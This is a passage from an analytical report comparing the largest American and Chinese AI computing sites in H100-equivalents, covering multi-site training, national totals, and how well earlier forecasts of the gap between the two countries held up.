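| 100 gigabits per second | 256 seconds | 93% |

Developers can reduce the waiting by sending data while the chips are still calculating, or by exchanging data less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers proposed a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their work. With 500 steps between exchanges, even the slowest link in the table would leave the chips waiting only 2.5% of the time. However, the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the training less effective. The original experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters, which is still 160 times smaller than LongCat.

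American companies with fast private networks haven't needed such shortcuts. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several data centers, which exchanged results at every step. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated fiber network to connect its Fairwater sites near Atlanta and in Wisconsin, about 1,000 km apart. By Epoch AI's figures, the two sites together have about 1.2 million H100e, over 80% of Colossus 2's capacity. If Microsoft can use them as a single cluster, the difference between the largest American site and the next few matters much less than the ranking suggests.

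Chinese state media made a bigger claim in December 2025 for a public network, the Future Network Test Facility, which connects about 40 cities for research. They reported that it could make data centers up to 2,000 km apart work at 98% of the efficiency of a single one. That is physically possible, since a fast enough link would keep the waiting time to a few percent. But the percentage means little without the number of chips at each end, the size of the model and the share of the network the job had to itself. Reaching 98% efficiency would be much easier with two small clusters than with two the size of Horinger.

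There is little sign that leading Chinese developers train a single model across several sites. Meituan describes a single 50,000-card cluster. The government's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme, which moves data centers inland, uses long-distance links to send each job to a place with cheap power and idle machines. That works well for answering users and running separate experiments, which don't require the sites to work as a single cluster.

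Better networks also can't make up for a shortage of chips. China built 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards in 2025, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half*. If each had exactly 10,000 cards as fast as an Ascend 910C, joining all of them would give:

42 × 10,000 × 0.76 ≈ 319,000 H100e

That is less than a quarter of Colossus 2. Linking would do more for ByteDance in Southeast Asia, where the chips are better and the distances are short. DayOne runs its sites in Singapore, Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam as one low-latency platform, according to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026). The new American rule counts "linked data centers", which share work over a network, as one data center when applying the limit on Chinese use.

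### What models from smaller clusters show

If a company can train an excellent model on a small cluster, a rival may gain little from a giant site. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of AI model development, citing Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. No Chinese site has even a tenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so the gap in model quality is smaller than the gap in site size.

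LongCat is the clearest example because Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. China AI Dispatch says this is much harder than running a finished model, since tens of thousands of chips have to work together on one calculation for weeks. The newsletter also calls the result "a proof of possibility, not a proof of parity". The run finished and produced a competitive model, but that doesn't show that the run was cheap or efficient, or that Meituan would have chosen those chips if it could have bought H100s.

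Kimi K3 is weaker evidence for small clusters. Its release drew American officials' attention to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the model may owe more to large foreign sites than to small ones in China. Moonshot evidently doesn't think it has enough capacity. It has since looked for Nvidia capacity in Europe, mainly to serve users, but it also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

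Successful models are also a biased sample, because developers seldom announce the runs that failed. DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Ascend chips, for example, became known only through press reports. And a good model from a small cluster doesn't show what the same team could have made with ten times the computing power. That would require comparing teams of similar skill with very different clusters, and the American and Chinese companies differ in too many other ways.

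### What a large site still makes possible

The main reply to all this is that a large site lets its owner do things that are slow or impossible on a small one. LongCat's training run would have taken Meituan about 33 days, by Cunningham's estimate. Colossus 2 has about 87 times the capacity of Meituan's cluster, so if the work divided perfectly among its chips:

33 days ÷ 87 ≈ 9 hours

In practice it would take longer, because adding chips to a job makes each chip less productive. The owner could instead use the same 33 days for a run with up to 87 times as much computation, or for dozens of experiments the size of LongCat. The experiments may be more valuable, because a developer that can test many designs at full scale is less likely to choose a bad one for its final run.

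Only a bigger training run needs a single site, or several with very fast links between them. Separate experiments, and copies of a finished model serving different users, can run in different places. For those purposes, a company with ten sites of 150,000 H100e each can do about as much as one with Colossus 2. The ratio between the largest sites is therefore a reasonable measure of the biggest training run each country could easily attempt, but a poor measure of how much research its companies can do or how many customers they can serve.

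The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A shortage of computing may explain part of the difference, but so could lower prices and giving models away.

### National totals

For research and customers, national totals are a better guide than the largest site, and they show a smaller American lead:

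| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site in the country | 1,475,000 H100e | 123,000 H100e | 12 |
| Share of the world's AI computing capacity added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 |
| The same, with half of the rest of the world counted as Chinese | 72% | about 19% | 4 |
| Data centers of all kinds, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2.3 |

The shares in the second row come from Epoch AI and are based on where the chips ended up, so Nusajaya counts as Malaysian. The third row is based on the assumption in Dean's 2025 forecast that China uses about half of the capacity outside the two countries. That assumption probably overstates China's share now that the United States has restricted rentals, but the second row understates it by leaving out everything Chinese companies rent abroad.

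The gigawatt figures, from Everlyn and colleagues, are the least useful for comparing AI because they include ordinary servers and empty halls and don't account for the difference in chips. The Chinese total is also hard to establish, since published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

Smuggling makes China's share of AI computing uncertain too. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing capacity, but the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. If only the smuggled amount varied across that range, China's total at that point would have been between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100e.

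## How fast the gap grew, measured against the forecasts

Between October 2024 and late November 2026, the largest American AI site grew from 100,000 H100e to 1,475,000. The largest known site in China grew from 10,000–15,000 H100e to about 123,000. The difference between them rose about fifteenfold, but the ratio rose only from 7–10 to about 12. In between, the ratio fell from 18 in October 2025 to about 3 that December.

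Most forecasts of the size of American sites came close. The forecasts that China would match them were wrong, depended on events that never happened, or can't be checked yet.

### The ratio since 2024

Each ratio is Epoch AI's estimate for the largest operating site in the United States divided by its estimate for the largest in China at the same time. The last column shows the ratio if VNET's Bayin campus holds Nvidia H20s instead of the Ascend 910Cs that Epoch AI assumes.

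| Date | Largest US site (H100e) | Largest Chinese site (H100e) | Ratio | Ratio if Bayin holds H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 100,000 | 10,000–15,000 | 7–10 | 7–10 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 | 10,000–15,000 | 13–20 | 13–20 |
| Late June 2025 | 300,000 | 19,000 (Horinger) | 16 | 16 |
| Mid-October 2025 | 388,000 | 21,000 (Bayin) | 18 | 20 |
| Late December 2025 | 471,000 | 123,000 (Bayin) | 3.8 | 11 |
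| Late March 2026 | 686,000 | 123,000 (Bayin) | 5.6 | 16 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 1,112,000 | 123,000 (Bayin) | 9 | 26 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 123,000 (Bayin) | 12 | 18 |

Bayin and Horinger opened in mid-2025, so the first two rows rely on an older dataset of GPU clusters, which Epoch AI has since retired. The largest Chinese machine recorded in that dataset as a single cluster opened in October 2024 with 20,000 chips. The public version rounds Chinese figures to one significant digit, so the 10,000 H100e listed for this cluster could be anything up to 15,000. Its listed speed of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second is equivalent to about 15,000 H100e, so the top of the range is more likely.

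Two larger entries may not belong in the comparison. One, from November 2024, has 20,000 H100e, but Epoch AI was unsure whether it was a single cluster. The other, from December, has 30,000 H100e and was not a single cluster. Counting it as one would make the February 2025 ratio just under 7. The dataset also missed most Chinese computing, so the early ratios are more likely to be too high than too low. But Tom's Hardware reported a government figure for an existing data center in Xinjiang that was equivalent to about 12,000 H100s, which fits the range in the table.

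The ratio therefore fell suddenly in 2025 before it rose. Bayin had one building open in October and four by 1 December, which multiplied its capacity by six. Microsoft's Fairwater site near Atlanta was still the largest American cluster that day, with 388,000 H100e, so the ratio was 3.2, the lowest in the series. The ratio roughly tripled in the eleven months to late November 2026 because the largest American cluster grew while the estimate for Bayin did not change.

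In November 2026, Cottier and Bye gave a ratio of about 14, which matches none of the figures in the table. They were comparing Colossus 2 with Huawei's campus at Horinger, their case study, and Epoch AI then still listed Colossus 2 at its June capacity:

1,112,000 ÷ 81,000 ≈ 14

Colossus 2's latest expansion raises that ratio to 18. Using Bayin instead of Horinger lowers it to 12.

### How far the errors reach

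If Bayin holds H20s, the ratio peaked at about 26 in June 2026 and fell to 18 by November, because Horinger doubled in August and overtook Bayin. Huawei's campus at Wuhu could lower the November figure a little further. So whether the gap widened in the second half of 2026 depends on which chips Bayin has, and nobody outside the companies involved has confirmed that.

The low point in December 2025 depends on a second assumption by Epoch AI, that each building at Bayin took three months to equip after workers finished the structure. If it took eight months, as at several American sites, Bayin would have had only 21,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and the ratio would have been about 22. The ratio would then have fallen to 5.6 in May 2026, when the fourth building opened, and risen to 9 in June. The ratio drops sharply and recovers either way, but the date of the drop could be wrong by almost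 half a year.

With Horinger as the largest Chinese site, Cottier and Bye's 90% interval gives a ratio between 10 and 41. Bayin has no published interval. If its uncertainty is proportionally the same, Bayin has between 55,000 and 214,000 H100e and the ratio is between 7 and 27. A ratio near 27 is unlikely, because if Bayin had only 55,000 H100e, Horinger would probably be larger and would replace it in the comparison.

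The growth of the ratio in 2026 is more certain than its level. An error in Bayin's size changes the December 2025 and November 2026 ratios by the same factor, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other. The threefold rise could still be too high if Bayin has grown since its last satellite image in May. If one more average building had opened by late November, the ratio would have been about 8, and if two had, it would have been about 6.

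Counting the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia as Chinese removes most of the gap and most of its growth. Epoch AI put Nusajaya at 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024, when Colossus 1 had about three times as much. The US-to-Chinese ratio was 1.7 in January 2026, 3.9 in June and 2.5 in late November, assuming four more buildings had opened by then.

### Scoring the forecasts of American growth

Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its dates for record-setting sites are usually within three months. A forecast that differs from Epoch's figures by less than these margins could be exactly right, so it is counted as correct in the scores below.

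| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest cluster has 1 million H100e and needs 1 GW in 2026 | Colossus 2 passed 1 million in June 2026, with 946 MW of IT power | Right |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Gap between clusters will "grow greatly" | Difference grew at least sevenfold; ratio ended within its early 2025 range | Right as a difference, unproven as a ratio |
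| Pilz and colleagues, April 2025 | Largest system has 500,000 H100e in June 2026 and 1 million in June 2027 | 1,112,000 in June 2026 | Too low; second figure reached a year early |
| Dean, April 2025 | World has 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, 12% of it Chinese | Roughly 40 million; China has 10–19% | Right |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | American share stays at 75% and Chinese share at 15% through 2027 | 72% and 10–19% | Right so far |
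| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Colossus 2 has 1.4 million H100e in 2026 | 1,475,000 in late November | Right |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | Five named sites pass 1 GW by July 2026 | One within three months of its date, two four months late, two not by late November | Mostly late |
| Cottier and Bye, November 2026 | Horinger stays far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028 | Still far behind | Not due |

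Aschenbrenner's forecast was the oldest and one of the most accurate. He expected the largest cluster to grow by a factor of 3.2 a year, and the record has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since September 2024. However, he was describing a single cluster, and Colossus 2 is a site with more than one. If those clusters are not networked together, nobody is known to have built the million-H100e cluster he described.

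Pilz and colleagues started from better data, but their forecast was less accurate because their growth rate of 2.5 times a year included government machines, which grew more slowly. They also found that the largest company-owned systems were growing 3.0 times a year, measured in the fastest number format each chip supported. Starting from Colossus 1's 200,000 H100e in March 2025, that rate gives about 790,000 for June 2026. The actual figure was 1.4 times that, right at the edge of the margin. Their use of 16-bit speeds doesn't explain the original forecast's error, because Nvidia's recent chips have about the same H100e rating in both formats.

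Amodei's prediction is the hardest to score. The ratio he used, between the largest American site and DeepSeek's entire stock of chips, rose from between 4 and 8 in early 2025 to about 42 in late 2026, which strongly supports him. The ratio between the largest American and Chinese sites doesn't, because it was already somewhere between 7 and 20 when he wrote. That range is wide partly because it is unclear when Colossus reached 200,000 chips. The older dataset gives February 2025 but notes some evidence that it happened by early December 2024.

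The world total in Dean's row is a rough check. Epoch AI estimated that chipmakers had delivered about 15 million H100e by November 2025, and it expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026. That makes 38 million before counting Google's and Amazon's own chips. China's share depends on how much capacity Chinese companies use in other countries.

Epoch AI's shorter-range projections were not much more reliable than its forecasts from the year before. In June 2026 it projected that Prometheus would have a million H100e by 1 October and that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 990,000 by mid-November. In late November Prometheus had 770,000. Cedar Rapids was not on Epoch AI's list of the five largest sites, so it had less than 769,000. The projections for Colossus 2 and Abilene were accurate, though nobody has confirmed that Abilene's last two buildings are open.

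The ratio of 6.3 inferred from the forecasts of national shares was about half the outcome. The American half of that calculation was accurate, with 1.4 million H100e predicted for Colossus 2. The Chinese half was too high, at 224,000 against 123,000. Epoch AI's national shares, 72% and about 10%, account for a ratio of 7.2. The rest comes from concentration:

12 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 1.7

Colossus 2 therefore holds about 1.7 times as large a fraction of American capacity as Bayin holds of Chinese capacity.

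The older dataset came closer, but only by accident. In 2025 Epoch AI listed planned machines as well as existing ones, including 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 for 2026. The largest Chinese plan was for 100,000 H100e, but it had no date and Epoch AI marked it as unlikely. Those two entries imply a ratio of 14. The same list also showed a Microsoft site in Wisconsin reaching 1.8 million H100e in 2026, which would make the ratio 18, but that site is not among the five largest either.

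Some forecasts of a widening gap in chips and national totals cover periods that have not ended yet. In late 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations expected the best American chips, then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, to be 17 times as powerful by 2027. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that China's total AI computing power would grow 2.7-fold between the end of 2025 and 2028. That is about 1.4-fold a year, much slower than the 2.25-fold a year that Dean expected for the world, so China's share will shrink if both forecasts are right.

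### Scoring the forecasts of parity

The same margins apply to the forecasts that China would match the American sites.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, September 2025 | Atlas 950 SuperCluster will be the world's most powerful cluster | Colossus 2's first cluster was larger by October 2025 | Wrong |
| Huawei, September 2025 | The same machine goes on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026 | No public sign of one by early December | Not due, but very unlikely |
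| Huawei, September 2025 | Atlas 960 SuperCluster, with 1 million H100e, follows in late 2027 | None yet | Not due |
| Online estimate, 2025 | Pooling all of Huawei's 910C dies would give 70–88% of Abilene's capacity in late 2026 | All 910Cs made would equal 78% | Arithmetic right, but nobody pooled them |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Three million H200s in 2026 could give China some of the largest sites | China received far fewer | Condition not met |
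| Huang, OpenAI and Musk | China could win the AI race or pass other countries in computing power | No date given | Cannot be scored |
| A defender of *AI 2027* | China has a serious chance of overtaking after 2030 | None yet | Not due |

The first cluster at Colossus 2 opened within about a month of the speech, ending Huawei's claim to the largest cluster. By late November 2026, the whole Colossus 2 site had 5.6 times the SuperCluster's planned capacity. Even if Huawei had delivered a SuperCluster on time and a customer had installed all of it in one place, the US lead would have fallen only from 12-fold to 5.6-fold.

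The claims about China's total stock of chips were better founded. Tom's Hardware's *Despite US sanctions, China has enough AI processors* reported SemiAnalysis's view that the country had enough to build the world's most powerful training cluster. This is a much weaker claim than a forecast that China would build one, but it held for a surprisingly long time. At the end of March 2026, the 910Cs Huawei had sold were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, and the largest site in the world had 686,000. By June, Colossus 2 was larger than any cluster the 910Cs could have formed. China's imported Nvidia chips might still have made up the difference, but only if the government had taken nearly every AI chip in the country for one site.

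In *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, the defender of *AI 2027* also expected China to be significantly behind in 2027. Nothing that happened in 2026 is evidence against either part of that forecast.

### What the ratio could do in 2027

Sites grow by a whole building or cluster at a time, so the ratio moves in jumps. One stage at Colossus 2 raised it from about 6 to 9 in June 2026. The next large jump could be downward. The US figures below combine projections from several months of 2026, and the Chinese figures assume that no other site in China overtakes Bayin.

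| Date | Projected change | Largest US site (H100e) | Largest Chinese site (H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Colossus 2 opens its third building | 1.82 million | 123,000 | 15 |
| September 2027 | Bayin opens the last of nine buildings | 1.82 million | 388,000 | 4.7 |
| October 2027 | Google's Goodnight site expands | 2.0 million | 388,000 | 5.2 |
| November 2027 | Cedar Rapids expands | 2.3 million | 388,000 | 5.9 |
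| Fourth quarter of 2028 | Stargate New Mexico opens | 4.6 million | 388,000 | 12 |

Bayin's remaining buildings will probably open one at a time, so the ratio would fall more gradually between February and September than the table suggests. If one of them has already opened, the February ratio would be about 10.

The low ratio in September 2027 also depends on chips that may not exist. Bayin would need about 350,000 more 910Cs to reach 388,000 H100e, and Epoch AI expects the foreign memory that most 910Cs use to run out by the end of 2026. Bayin's owner could install Ascend 950DTs instead, but they provide fewer H100e per megawatt. At the rate Epoch AI projects for Horinger's next building, the extra 479 MW at Bayin would add only about 131,000 H100e, for a total of 254,000 and a ratio of about 7.

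SemiAnalysis expects Colossus 2 to pass three million H100e by late 2027, which would make it about eight times the size of Bayin, even if Bayin reaches its full projected size.

Z.ai's gigawatt data center would bring the current ratio down to 4.3 if the company filled it with 910Cs. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at around 812,000 chips of all kinds, and filling the data center would take more than half that number. SMIC's most advanced stable production line was already running at more than 93% of capacity.

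Money may be less of a limit. According to the same article, Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion on AI data centers over five years. At Horinger's estimated cost per H100e, that would buy about 3.7 million H100e, or two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. But the plan is for a nationwide grid of data centers, so even if the chips were available, much of the money would go to sites too small to affect the ratio.
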